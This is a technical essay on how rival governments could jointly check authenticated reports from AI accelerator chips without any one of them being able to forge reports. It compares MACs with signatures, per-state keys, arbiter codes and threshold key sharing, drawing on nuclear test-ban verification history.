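# Splitting custody of symmetric chip-verification keys among rival governments

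## Why whoever can check a chip's report can also forge one

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind large AI models. Several governments want to know where these chips are and what their owners do with them. One way to find out is to have the chip send a message, called a report, about its identity, location, firmware or amount of use. The chip protects the report with a secret stored inside it, to stop anyone from altering or inventing the report on the way. A verifying state is a government with a right to check reports, and the host state is the government on whose territory the chip runs.

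A chip's reports can be authenticated in two ways. With a digital signature, the chip signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. With a message authentication code (MAC), the chip and the checker share the same secret key. MACs are simple, and a quantum computer would not break them, but anyone who holds the key to check reports can also forge them. This hardly matters when a bank checks its own cash machines, but it may defeat the purpose of verification between rival governments. Splitting custody of the key means letting several states check a chip's reports while ensuring that no state can forge one alone.

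### What chips report today

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers to list what a chip might attest: how much computation a training run used, which accelerators are in the same cluster, and where the chip is. They expect such reports to help states check one another's compliance with agreements on military AI or access to advanced hardware.

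Today's chips report less. NVIDIA's reference list for the results of such a check, *GPU Claims*, includes fields for the hardware model, a unique identifier, the firmware and driver versions, and whether the debugging facilities are on. It has no field for location or for computation performed. Location needs a separate method, which Ansari (2026) describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the responder is within 1,500 kilometres. But anyone who holds the chip's key can respond. Someone with a copy could answer from the building next to the landmark while the chip ran on another continent. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point to the same weakness, noting that an adversary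 with physical access might extract the key.

Governments are already acting on reports of this kind. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) reports that customers use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool to prove the identity and location of more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The tool's records feed audits by the US Commerce Department, and Nvidia will make it compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to track chips by facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, favours one central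 system of timed location checks, backed by physical inspections. To avoid conflicts of interest, it would have a third party run the servers, with certification from the Commerce Department.

In all of these arrangements, the reports ultimately go to one government. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. Whether or not the allegation is true, a government that makes it is unlikely to accept a report about chips on its soil because the US government vouches for it.

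### Signatures, and what a quantum computer would do to them

Nvidia's chips sign their reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the company's confidential-computing mode, describes the procedure. Nvidia fuses a unique secret, the device identity key, into each processor and issues a certificate for it. At start-up the chip derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key certifies this second key. The checker follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It then asks for a report, verifies the signature, and compares the report's measurements with Nvidia's reference values for genuine firmware. The report also contains a random number that the checker has just sent, which lets the checker reject old reports. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper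 on confidential AI, describes this use of a random number for Nvidia's Hopper generation.

The checker doesn't need a secret at any step. Ten rival states could all check the same signature without gaining the ability to make one. They would still depend on Nvidia for the reference values and the lists of revoked certificates, which come from the company's online services.

RSA signatures rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve signatures on the difficulty of a related problem, the discrete logarithm. In 1994, Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for both. Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could work out a chip's private key from its public key, then sign anything as that chip. According to NVIDIA (2025), its network devices attest with signatures based on the elliptic curve P-384. Fixing the problem later would be expensive, because hardware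 needs replacing when a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete, according to a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, relayed by Ansari.

MACs have no public key for Shor's algorithm to attack. The general quantum attack on them is Grover's search algorithm, which finds one key among 2^k possibilities in roughly 2^(k/2) steps. Finding a 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps, far beyond any foreseeable machine. Doubling the key length offsets the speed-up.

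Chip designers could use quantum-resistant signatures instead of MACs, and the industry has begun to adopt them. DMTF (2025), the standards body behind SPDM, a protocol by which hardware components authenticate one another, announced support for them in June 2025. The vendor PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management* names SPDM 1.4, of May 2025, as the first version with that support, and lists the signature standard ML-DSA among its algorithms. Caliptra 2.0, an open design for the security block at the base of a chip's chain of trust, also supports ML-DSA, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). The reason to prefer MACs is therefore caution. ML-DSA depends on the hardness of certain lattice problems, a more specialised assumption than a MAC needs, and a treaty might have to rely for decades on whatever its parties put into silicon. Hash-based signatures, which anyone can check,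 address much of the same concern because they need only a sound hash function.

### How a MAC works, and how its checker forges

A MAC is a function that takes a secret key k and a message m and returns a short tag, t = MAC(k, m). Wichs and Hamlin (2015), in *Statistical Authentication and Secret Sharing*, define its security by a game. Someone draws a key at random. An attacker picks a message, sees its tag, and wins by producing a valid tag for a different message. The MAC is ε-secure if no attacker wins with probability above ε.

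One check of a chip runs like this:

1. The chip and the checker both hold k.
2. The checker draws a fresh random challenge c and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip writes its report m, computes t = MAC(k, c followed by m), and sends back m and t.
4. The checker computes MAC(k, c followed by m) for itself and compares the result with t. If the two agree, the report is genuine and new.

The challenge prevents replay. Without it, a host state could record a compliant report in March, move the chip in April and send the March report again in June.

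Wichs and Hamlin give a MAC whose key is a pair of numbers (x, y) and whose tag for a message m is the remainder when xm + y is divided by a prime p. Suppose p is 101, the key is (17, 42), and the number 5 stands for the challenge together with the report "in Singapore". The chip computes 17 × 5 + 42 = 127, which leaves 26. The checker does the same calculation using the same key, also gets 26, and accepts the report. Now suppose 9 stands for the same challenge with the report "in Shanghai". The checker can compute 17 × 9 + 42 = 195, which leaves 94. The pair (9, 94) is a forgery, because the tag is valid but the chip never produced it. No laboratory could detect the forgery, because the chip would have sent the same tag with that report.

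An outsider who has seen only the pair (5, 26) has to guess the tag on 9, with one chance in 101 of being right, because for each possible tag there is exactly one key that fits both it and the pair. With a 128-bit prime the chance is negligible, and no amount of computing power, quantum or otherwise, improves it.

This simple MAC is secure for only one message per key. From (5, 26) and (9, 94), anybody can compute x = (94 − 26) / (9 − 5) = 17, and then y. Wichs and Hamlin state that, for security against unlimited computing power, authenticating q messages with a forging chance of 2^−r takes a key of (q + 1)r bits. One report a day over five years, at r = 128, would need about 29 kilobytes of secret key per chip. Practical designs such as HMAC, which builds a MAC from a hash function, use a single short key for a practically unlimited number of reports, assuming the hash function is sound.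 The forging problem is the same with either kind of MAC, because step 4 still consists of making the tag.

A state gains the power to forge reports by holding the key, not by learning the result of a check. Suppose it could submit a report and a tag to a trustworthy process that answered only "valid" or "invalid". The state could then check the report, but to forge a 128-bit tag it would still have to guess, with one chance in 2^128 per attempt. Any scheme that lets rivals check reports with one shared key has to find such a process or build one out of parties who do not trust each other.

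### The same problem in nuclear test monitoring

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, encountered this problem in designs for monitoring a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The monitoring messages had to go through the country being monitored, the "host". The host wanted to read every message before it left, to check that it contained the agreed data and wasn't being used for espionage. The other side wanted to be sure that the host hadn't forged the message.

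Simmons (1985) explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a 1984 Eurocrypt paper, that a host given a single secret key in advance can decrypt and inspect the message, but can also encrypt an undetectable forgery. In a single-key system, the host can at best be given each key just after its use. Until then, the host has to trust that nothing improper is going out, and if the message is long, it may not accept that risk. "There is no way of avoiding this problem for single key systems," Simmons wrote. With two keys, the host can get the decryption key beforehand and read everything, but it cannot work out the encryption key it would need to forge a message.

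Simmons had to guard against forgery only by the host, because the monitoring side could trust itself. When several verifying states share a MAC key, any of them could forge a report, so the others have as much reason to distrust it as Simmons had to distrust the host.

Signatures brought a different problem, the one in the paper's title, which is that they can carry hidden messages. The ElGamal signature scheme uses a fresh random number each time. Simmons showed that a signer can replace that number with a secret message, which a receiver with a copy of the signing key can read, while everybody else sees an ordinary valid signature. The elliptic-curve signatures now in wide use descend from ElGamal's scheme and use the same kind of random number, so a host state that suspects a foreign chip of spying could object to its signatures as well. An ordinary MAC has one correct tag for each key,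 challenge and report, so a chip that hid a message in the tag would fail an honest verifier's check. That favours MACs, but only modestly, because a dishonest chip has other places to hide messages.

### One master key behind every chip

A checker with a million chips to watch needs a million keys. The usual economy is to derive them all from one. The maker, or whoever runs the system, draws a master key K and computes for the chip with serial number i the key

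k_i = F(K, i),

where F is a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The chip receives only k_i. When a report arrives, the checker reads the serial number, computes k_i again from K and verifies the tag. There is no table of keys to store or update.

A host that cuts open chip 4,711 and extracts its key can forge reports only for that chip, because k_4711 reveals nothing useful about the master key K. But a thief who copies K can compute the key of every chip, including chips the factory has not made yet, because serial numbers are not secret. Nobody could detect the theft from the reports. Storing independent random keys in a database instead would help only a little, because a million 32-byte keys take up 32 megabytes, which a spy could carry out as easily as K.

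Signature systems also have a master secret, the key the maker uses to certify its chips. A thief could use it to certify chips that do not exist, or to issue a second certificate for a real chip. In the second case, a state that had recorded the chip's original public key would notice that the public key had changed, whereas forging reports with a stolen MAC key causes no change that a state could detect.

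### Who might forge, and four tests

The host state has the most obvious motives for forging a report. It may want a chip in a military laboratory to report that it is in a commercial data centre, a chip with altered firmware to report the approved version, or a busy chip to report that it was idle. It also possesses the chip, which gives it opportunities that no other party has.

The chip maker's state can pressure the company that installs the keys. That state might keep copies and use them to fabricate evidence against a rival, or to cover for an ally whose chips have been moved. Other verifying states may also want to incriminate a neighbour, or to discredit an agreement they regret signing. Most large powers would both host their own chips and check those of other states.

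The mere possibility of forgery can also undermine genuine reports. If five governments hold the key and a genuine report shows a violation, the accused can claim that one of the five forged it, and nobody can use the tag to disprove this.

An arrangement of keys that is fit for rivals would have to pass four tests:

1. No single state can forge. No government acting alone can produce a valid tag on a report that the chip did not send.
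2. Every state can check. Each verifying state reaches its own answer on whether a report is genuine, without taking another state's word for it.
3. The evidence is transferable. A state that has received a genuine report can convince a party that took no part in the check, such as an arbitrator.
4. No single state can stop the checking. If one verifying state refuses to cooperate or sends nonsense, the others can still finish.

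No arrangement of keys can stop the host from unplugging a chip, though the verifying states can at least see that its reports have stopped. The fourth test therefore concerns those states.

Giving every verifying state the same MAC key passes the second and fourth tests. It fails the first because every holder can forge reports, and it therefore also fails the third, because a tag that any of several parties could have made won't persuade an arbitrator. A digital signature passes all four tests as long as the signature scheme remains unbroken and the private key exists only inside the chip. Any split of a symmetric key should be held to the same standard, but the first and fourth tests conflict, because requiring more states for each check makes reports harder to forge and checks easier to block.

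Ansari groups the hardware proposals in the compute-governance literature from 2022 to 2026 into 20 mechanisms, none of which divides a symmetric checking key among governments. The closest is joint control over training. In one version, a large training run starts only after every required party has signed its approval. In another, a chip's operating licence needs the consent of all, or a majority, of a set of governments. Ansari rates the idea as speculative, notes that no prototype exists, and lists key management and unresponsive signatories among the open questions. Even a working version would use signatures to share the power to permit a computation. It would not solve the problem of how states that share a MAC key could check a report without also being able to forge one.

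## The case for giving every state its own key

Instead of sharing a key, rival states can each have their own. The chip holds a separate secret key for each verifying state and attaches a separate tag for each of them to every report. A state could still forge its own tag, but this would not deceive the others, because each state checks only its own. The idea predates AI chips and comes from the same test-ban monitoring work at Sandia in which Simmons explained why a single shared key fails.

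### Chained keys for a test ban

Test-ban monitoring has to guard against forgery by the host, but the host also fears that the monitor will invent data and accuse it of a test. Other governments need to know which of the two to believe. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, countries negotiating over nuclear weapons usually assume that the others will cheat if they are confident they won't be caught.

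Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, proposed linking two or more private authentication channels in a chain, so that each party needs to trust only the link it supplied. With two parties, for example, the monitor's device could authenticate the sensor's data with the monitor's key, and the host's device could then authenticate the result with the host's key. A complete message needs both authentications, so neither side can forge a message alone.

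Simmons reported that nobody has to keep any of the data secret from another party at any time, which meets the host's worry about espionage. He also reported that no group smaller than the full set of parties can produce an undetectable forgery, that no party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data, and that the parties can convince an arbiter that the data are genuine. After almost two decades of development at Sandia, he considered the technical problem solved.

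He did assume that the monitoring system already existed and that any cheating would consist of tampering with its data. That is harder to assume for a chip. In a chain of devices, each side can trust the one it supplied, whereas the keys of five governments would all sit in one piece of silicon from one manufacturer. The chain also gives the host a key, which is still worth copying. If all the verifying states conspired to frame a host, they could produce every tag except the host's own.

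In the 1970s the defence contractor TRW applied the same principle to missiles. It designed a system for the US National Security Agency (NSA) to authenticate messages from sensors in missile silos, to help monitor the SALT II arms treaty. *A New Family of Authentication Protocols*, by Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues, describes a scheme in which a Soviet device would encrypt each message and an American device would encrypt the result. Once all interested parties had logged the message, each side would give its key to the other and to third parties such as the United Nations. A forger could then do little with a key, because a forged message would not match the logs. When the technique became public in 1983, its supporters preferred it to RSA signatures because they thought public-key methods added little when neither superpower would trust a device the other had built.

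The history of this design is shaky. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) recalled a 1978 US plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In this account, the messages needed digital signatures that the United States could not forge, which does not sound much like double encryption. Klaus Schmeh noted in a 2018 ScienceBlogs post that Simmons wrote a 1996 version of the account some 20 years after the events and based its illustrations on notes he no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the MX missile, because SALT II did not require cuts in Minuteman numbers. The plan was never used, which Simmons attributed to its cost. The design is therefore evidence of what engineers thought two superpowers might accept, but not of a system that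 rivals relied on.

Sandia later recommended public-key authentication instead for multilateral arrangements (Draelos 1996, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*), and by 2014 the test ban treaty's monitoring stations were signing their data with elliptic-curve signatures. That made sense for a treaty with well over 100 member states. But a handful of states checking AI chips are closer to the two-party case, and a quantum computer would break elliptic-curve signatures.

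### Five keys and five tags

The modern version drops the chain and puts the tags side by side. With five verifying states it runs like this:

1. Each state j draws its own master key K_j and derives from it a key for the chip with serial number i, k_j = F(K_j, i). The chip receives all five of these keys. (Whether rivals can trust the loading is a separate problem.)
2. To request a report, each state sends the chip a fresh random challenge.
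3. The chip writes one report m that contains all five challenges, and computes five tags, t_j = MAC(k_j, m).
4. The chip sends m with the five tags. State j recomputes t_j and compares.

Putting all the challenges into one report means every tag covers the same content. If the chip sent each state a separate report, it could report its location as Singapore to one and Shanghai to another, with a valid tag on each.

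Five 128-bit tags take up 80 bytes. An ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, and a signature under the hash-based standard, SLH-DSA, takes up 7,856 to 49,856 bytes. Tags for 151 states would together still be shorter than the smallest ML-DSA signature, and tags for all 193 members of the United Nations would take up 3,088 bytes. The chip also has to store the keys, which take up 160 bytes for five states at 256 bits per key.

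*Lower Bounds for Multicast Message Authentication* (Boneh, Durfee and Franklin, 2001) explains why this arrangement is secure. No coalition of receivers can fool a receiver outside it, because the coalition lacks that receiver's key. Even if four of five governments were corrupt and pooled everything they knew, they could not forge a report for the fifth. Similarly, a spy who copies one state's master key can deceive that state about every chip, but the other four can go on checking as before.

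Three of the four tests for rivals therefore look easy to meet. No state can forge a report that another would accept, each state reaches its own answer, and none can stop the others from checking. The fourth test, transferable evidence, is harder to meet.

Banks used keys of this kind for years. When SWIFT, the system for international bank transfers, started in the mid-1970s, each pair of corresponding banks had its own MAC key, which they exchanged by hand. Either bank could have forged a message from the other, so the network also kept logs at several independently managed facilities to establish who had sent what. Anderson and colleagues note that such logging is expensive. Rival governments would also have to agree on who keeps the logs.

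### Why the number of checkers matters

The total length of the tags grows with the number of checkers, and Boneh and colleagues proved that better design cannot entirely avoid this. They define a multicast MAC as any scheme in which one sender authenticates messages to n receivers who hold secret keys. If a secure multicast MAC had a whole tag of only n − m bits, anyone could turn it into a digital signature scheme that was almost as secure, adding at most 2^−m to a forger's chances.

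To convert the multicast MAC into a signature scheme, the signer picks a random subset of the n receivers and publishes their keys, which together become the public key. A tag counts as a valid signature if it verifies under every published key. There are only 2^(n−m) possible tags, and each is valid for one particular set of receivers, out of 2^n possible sets. The chance that any tag is valid for exactly the published subset is therefore at most 2^−m. So if a forger found a valid signature for a new message, the tag would almost certainly also be valid for some receiver whose key is still secret, and the security of the multicast MAC rules that out.

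A short and fast multicast MAC would thus be a short and fast signature scheme, and Boneh and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find one without an unexpected advance in signature design. For 10,000 checkers and m = 80, a value they consider sufficient, the theorem covers tags of up to 9,920 bits (1,240 bytes). The plain scheme with one tag per checker needs 160,000 bytes, while a single ML-DSA signature serves any number of checkers, so there is little reason to give 10,000 checkers a key each. For five states, n − m is negative and the theorem does not apply.

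Designers can save space if they need to protect only against small coalitions. Boneh and colleagues adapt a construction by Canetti and others that joins many one-bit tags made under different keys. The combined tag is 4e(κ + 1) ln n ln(1/ε) bits long, where e is about 2.718, n is the number of checkers, ε is the chance of failure and every coalition has fewer than κ members. For 10,000 checkers, coalitions of at most two and ε = 2^−128, the tag is about 4,400 bytes. For five states, the same formula gives nearly 800 bytes, which is roughly ten times the length of five ordinary tags and protects only against smaller coalitions than they do.

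### A good tag for one state and a bad tag for another

Suppose state A receives a report that places a chip in a forbidden laboratory. A's tag is good, but when A shows the report to state B, B's tag turns out to be bad. A may have written the report itself and filled in a random number for B's tag. The chip may also have been rigged to send B a bad tag, or the host may have altered the tag on its way out of the country. B cannot tell which of these happened, so A looks like a forger even if it did nothing wrong.

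Hanaoka, Shikata and colleagues (2002), in *Efficient and Unconditionally Secure Digital Signatures*, call this attack "transfer with a trap". They describe it for multireceiver authentication codes, an older family of schemes for broadcasting to several key holders. These codes work when everyone receives the same broadcast, but they fail when one recipient passes a message to another. Boneh and colleagues pictured the sender as a television station and treated proof to third parties as unnecessary overhead, but that proof is almost the whole purpose for states that want to accuse one another of breaking a treaty.

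A host that only relays reports is easy to guard against. The chip can compute the five tags as before, then a second set of five, each covering the report and the whole first set. This takes 160 bytes. If the host changes B's tag in the first set, A's second tag no longer verifies, and A rejects the report before accusing anybody. If A accepts the report, it knows that the chip made B's first tag. The host can still ruin a report for everyone, as it could by cutting the cable.

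Compromised chips are a different matter, because they could put a bad tag in the first set and then hide it by producing good ones. But a compromised chip could also report a false location with five valid tags, so states that distrust the chips that much have a larger problem than disagreement over tags.

An arbitrator without a key still cannot check the tags. The smallest change that would fix this is to give the arbitrator a key as well, which adds 16 bytes to each set of tags. A state that steals this key could deceive the arbitrator, but not the other states. The parties would have to choose the arbitrator before the factory makes the chips, and a wider audience, such as the UN General Assembly, would have to trust the arbitrator's finding. Alternatively, all the states could reveal their keys for the disputed chip. If every tag then matches, only the chip or all the key holders together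 could have made the report, as in Simmons's chain. To stop a state from revealing a false key, the states could publish hashes of their keys at the start. But a single state could leave the proof incomplete by refusing to reveal its key, and the chip would need new keys after the others were revealed.

### Codes with an arbiter

Cryptographers have looked for a better safeguard than adding key holders. Traditional authentication assumes that the sender and the receiver trust each other. *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (Simmons, 1987) describes a common US military procedure in which both ends held matching sealed packets, each containing a random code from the NSA. Anyone with access to a packet could make a false message look genuine, so two people generally had to guard it. This protects the code from outsiders but does not help when one end suspects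 the other.

Simmons (1990), in *A Cartesian Product Construction for Unconditionally Secure Authentication Codes that Permit Arbitration*, gave the sender and the receiver different secrets and added an arbiter. In codes of this type, the receiver secretly chooses which tags it will accept for each possible message and tells the arbiter. The arbiter picks one of the acceptable tags for each message and tells only the sender. If there are 2^256 possible tags and the receiver accepts 2^128 of them, an outsider's guess has a 2^−128 chance of being accepted. A receiver that invents a message has the same chance of getting past the arbiter, because it knows which tags it would accept but not which one the sender would have used. The sender cannot send a different acceptable tag and later disown it, because it doesn't know any others.

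For rival states, the weak point is the arbiter, who knows both sides' secrets and could frame either of them. Simmons acknowledged that sender and receiver no longer need to trust each other only because both must trust the arbiter unconditionally. He added that Brickell and Stinson had found a version with several arbiters that avoids this, but it requires exchanging much more key material beforehand and sending longer messages. Both versions have one designated receiver, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out, so five states would need five codes and still could not pass a report from one to another.

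### Signatures made from secret keys

Hanaoka, Shikata and colleagues (2000), in *Unconditionally Secure Digital Signature Schemes Admitting Transferability*, went further, with the first signatures that need no unproven assumption and that recipients can provably pass on safely, any number of times. Unlike ordinary signatures, schemes like theirs give every checker its own secret key. That is unavoidable, according to Shikata, Hanaoka and colleagues (2002), in *Security Notions for Unconditionally Secure Signature Schemes*. If opponents have unlimited computing power, each checker's key must stay secret from all the other checkers and, in any scheme that allows even a tiny rate of error, from the signer too. A chip that holds all five MAC keys breaks this rule, which is why it can set traps.

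A small version of the 2002 scheme by Hanaoka and colleagues shows how keeping keys from the signer helps. It has one chip and assumes that no two parties conspire. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 is kept. A dealer draws two random lines, F0(y) = 10 + 3y and F1(y) = 7 + 20y, and gives them to the chip. State A receives a secret position, 4, and the heights of the two lines there, 22 and 87. State B receives the position 9 and the heights 37 and 86.

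To sign a message m, the chip publishes the whole line F0 + m × F1. In this example m is again 5, which stands for the challenge together with the report "in Singapore", and the published line is 45 + 2y. At A's position, y = 4, the line's value is 45 + 2 × 4 = 53. From its own numbers A expects 22 + 5 × 87 = 457, which also leaves a remainder of 53, so it accepts. B gets 63 both ways and accepts too.

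To pass A's check but not B's, the chip has to publish a different line that crosses the true one exactly at A's position. The line 41 + 3y would work, since its height is 53 at position 4 and 68 at position 9. But two different lines cross at most once, and A's position is hidden from the chip, so the chance that they cross there is one in 101.

State A has no better chance of forging a message. If A wants to convince B of message 9, "in Shanghai", it can work out that the correct line has height 98 at position 4. But 101 lines pass through that point, one for each slope, and only one of them has the height B expects at position 9.

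Replacing 101 with a 128-bit prime makes these chances negligible. To withstand coalitions of up to ω parties, the dealer replaces the lines with functions of ω variables, and each signature consists of ω + 1 numbers. For ω = 4, that is five 128-bit numbers, or 80 bytes, the same length as five ordinary tags.

Key storage is the scheme's main burden, because each set of keys can sign only one report. At ω = 4, the chip needs ten numbers, or 160 bytes, for every report it will sign. One report a day for five years requires about 290 kilobytes of secrets per chip, compared with 160 bytes in total for five ordinary MAC keys. The dealer is another difficulty because it knows every secret. Hanaoka and colleagues note that it may erase them after delivery, but rival states would have to believe that it had.

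A newer family of schemes needs no dealer. Wright, Abadi and Puthoor (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices*, extend one of these and suggest the name "transferable MACs". In the basic scheme, adapted to five states, the chip generates 25k small MAC keys, where k sets the level of security, and gives 5k of them to each state. Each state shuffles its keys into five piles, keeps one pile and secretly sends one to each of the other four. A report carries a tag for every key, and a state accepts it if enough of the tags it can check are correct. The chip knows all the keys but no longer knows which state holds which, so it cannot aim bad tags at one state, and any it sends will affect all five at about the same rate.

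Wright and colleagues ran their version, which also splits the signing among several parties, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. With a trusted dealer, 20 checkers and k = 100, making a partial signature took about 45 milliseconds and checking a full one about 145, so computing time is not the obstacle. But at the same k, with 128-bit tags and five states, a signature would be 2,500 tags long, or 40,000 bytes, and each key still works only once. The security proofs also hold only if no more than half of the checkers conspire, so among five states the scheme tolerates two cheats, whereas plain separate tags tolerate four.

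These schemes don't seem worthwhile for AI chips. They protect honest states against a chip that tries to make them disagree, but not against one that gives them all the same false report. A second set of ordinary tags, which adds 80 bytes, is enough to protect against a host that tampers with the tags in transit. Most treaty parties would also not need unconditional security if they already trust hash functions and 256-bit keys.

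### States that join late

A government that joins the agreement in 2032 has no key in chips made in 2028. If the chips used public-key signatures, it would only need a copy of the public keys. With separate MAC keys, either someone has to put a new secret into chips already running on a rival's territory, or the newcomer has to rely on the older members' checks.

The designers could include spare keys from the beginning. Eleven 32-byte spares would take up 352 bytes and leave room for 16 states in all. But whoever holds a spare until a new member claims it could later deceive that member. The founding states could split each spare among themselves so that only all of them together could misuse it, but this brings back key splitting for this one purpose. In an unconditional scheme with a dealer, a newcomer only has to get a key from the dealer, but this requires the dealer to keep its secrets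 instead of erasing them. Without a dealer, the states would have to repeat their exchange of keys with the newcomer. Departures are simpler because the key a departing state takes with it can't be used to deceive anyone else.

### When one key would still be better

Some chips may have room for only one symmetric key, but firmware might still be able to derive a separate key for each state from the chip's single secret k, as F(k, 1), F(k, 2) and so on. Whoever installs k would compute these keys, hand them out and destroy its copy of k. The states would have to trust the installer to do this, and could not choose their own keys. If the circuitry can produce only one tag under one fixed key, and new firmware cannot change that, separate keys are impossible. The states then have to divide the one key among themselves or leave it with somebody else.

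A treaty may also need a single verdict, for example if an authentic report of a violation automatically triggers an inspection. With separate keys, five governments check the report in private and announce five results, and any of them can lie. An ally of the accused can claim that its own tag is bad, and the others cannot disprove this unless the ally reveals its key. The treaty could settle such disputes by majority vote, but the inspection would then depend on how governments vote as well as on the cryptography. If the states held one key jointly and could check that everyone followed the procedure, they would get one result that no member could privately misreport. The host might also prefer this, because no single government could authenticate a leaked report and act on it alone.

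## The case for splitting one key into pieces that are never joined

States that want one joint verdict on each report can hold a single key together, as long as no state has all of it. The usual tool is secret sharing, which divides a secret into shares so that only certain groups of holders can recover it. Ordinary secret sharing protects a MAC key only until the first check, when the states must combine their shares to use it. Two papers from the 1990s show how to keep a key usable after that, by having each state compute with its own share and send only the result.

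### Sharing a secret

The simplest way to split a key uses exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Suppose the key is 1011. A dealer draws a random string, 0110, and gives it to state A. State B receives the XOR of that string and the key, which is 1101. When the two states XOR their shares, they get 1011 back. A's share alone is useless, because each of the sixteen possible keys fits it equally well. The same method works for a 256-bit key. Recovering the key requires every share, so either state can block the other, and if one share is lost, so is the key.

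Adi Shamir's 1979 method allows other thresholds. In a t-of-n scheme, any t of the n holders can recover the secret, but no group of t − 1 can. For 2-of-3, the dealer hides the secret as the height of a random line at position zero. If the secret is 17 and the slope is 5, the line is 17 + 5z, again keeping only remainders after division by 101. States A, B and C receive its heights at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 22, 27 and 32. Two points determine a line, so A and B can calculate the height at zero as 2 × 22 − 27 = 17. One point fits 101 lines, one for each possible secret, so a single state learns nothing about the secret. For a higher threshold, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree t − 1, which takes t points to determine.

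### Why rebuilding the key defeats the purpose

To check a report with a key shared in this way, two states would pool their shares, rebuild the key, compute the tag and compare it with the report's tag. Whoever computes the tag then has the key and can forge that chip's reports for as long as the chip runs, since nobody can verify that the key has been deleted. Desmedt and Frankel (1991), in *Shared generation of authenticators and signatures*, rejected plain key sharing because "once used the key is revealed". They proposed that each holder compute a partial result from its share and send it to a combiner that nobody needs to trust.

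The Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s, had a secret key split between two trustees. According to *A Simple Method for Generating and Sharing Pseudo-Random Functions* (Micali and Sidney, 1995), each trustee generated a random string for every chip, and the chip XORed the two strings to get its key. For an authorised wiretap, both trustees gave their strings to the FBI, which then had the whole key. That was arguably acceptable, since the FBI was supposed to read the messages. But a state that rebuilds a MAC key to check one report also gains the ability to forge reports, which nobody intended.

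### Computing a tag from shares

Partial results are easy to combine with some MACs, including the simple MAC from Wichs and Hamlin, whose tag is the remainder of xm + y. In the earlier example, where remainders are taken after dividing by 101, the key was (17, 42) and the tag on message 5, the report "in Singapore", was 26. The states already have shares of 17. A second random line, 42 + 30z, gives them 72, 1 and 31 as shares of 42. State A now computes a tag using its two shares as the key, 22 × 5 + 72, which leaves 81. State B computes 27 × 5 + 1, which leaves 35. Combining these as before gives 2 × 81 − 35 = 127, which leaves 26. This is the correct tag, and neither 17 nor 42 has appeared on anyone's computer.

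That key is good for only one report. *Distributed Pseudo-random Functions and KDCs* (Naor, Pinkas and Reingold, 1999) gives a version that lasts longer. The chip's key is a polynomial with ℓ coefficients, and the states hold shares of every coefficient. Its security needs no unproven assumption as long as no attacker collects ℓ tags. With 128-bit numbers and one report a day over five years, the key is 29 kilobytes, no longer than a single checker would need, whether three states share it or fifteen. Each state would store 29 gigabytes for a million chips, which is no obstacle. However, a report that doesn't fit into a single number has to be hashed first, and the designers would then want 256-bit numbers, which doubles the storage.

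The states can also renew their shares without touching the chip, by dealing out shares of zero and adding them to the old ones. The line 0 + 40z gives A 40, B 80 and C 19, so their shares of 17 become 62, 6 and 51. A and B still get 2 × 62 − 6 = 118, which leaves 17. But a spy who stole A's old share in March and B's new share in June gets 2 × 22 − 6 = 38 instead of 17. The members can use a similar procedure to create a share for a government that joins late.

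The key permits only a limited number of tags, and every joint computation uses one up, even if the report is made up. A state that got the others to help it with enough invented reports could work out the whole polynomial and forge tags from then on.

HMAC and other practical MACs avoid this limit, but they scramble the key so thoroughly that a tag made with A's share and a tag made with B's share can't be combined into the tag made with the full key. Sharing such a MAC requires a different method.

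### Subkeys

Micali and Sidney use many keys instead of dividing one. Each subkey is a complete, independent key for a pseudorandom function F, and the chip XORs the outputs under all the subkeys into a single tag. To decide which states get which subkeys for a t-of-n threshold, Naor and colleagues create one subkey for every group of n − t + 1 states and give it to each member of that group.

For 2-of-3, the groups are pairs. There are three subkeys, s_AB, s_AC and s_BC, and each state holds two. Writing m for the report together with its challenge, the chip computes

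tag = F(s_AB, m) XOR F(s_AC, m) XOR F(s_BC, m).

If the three outputs are 0110, 1011 and 0001, the tag is 1100. State A can compute the first two outputs but not the third, because it lacks s_BC. It asks B or C for the third output, 0001, which is called a partial tag. A can then compute the full tag and compare it with the chip's. The partial tag doesn't help A with any other report, because a pseudorandom function's outputs on different inputs look unrelated.

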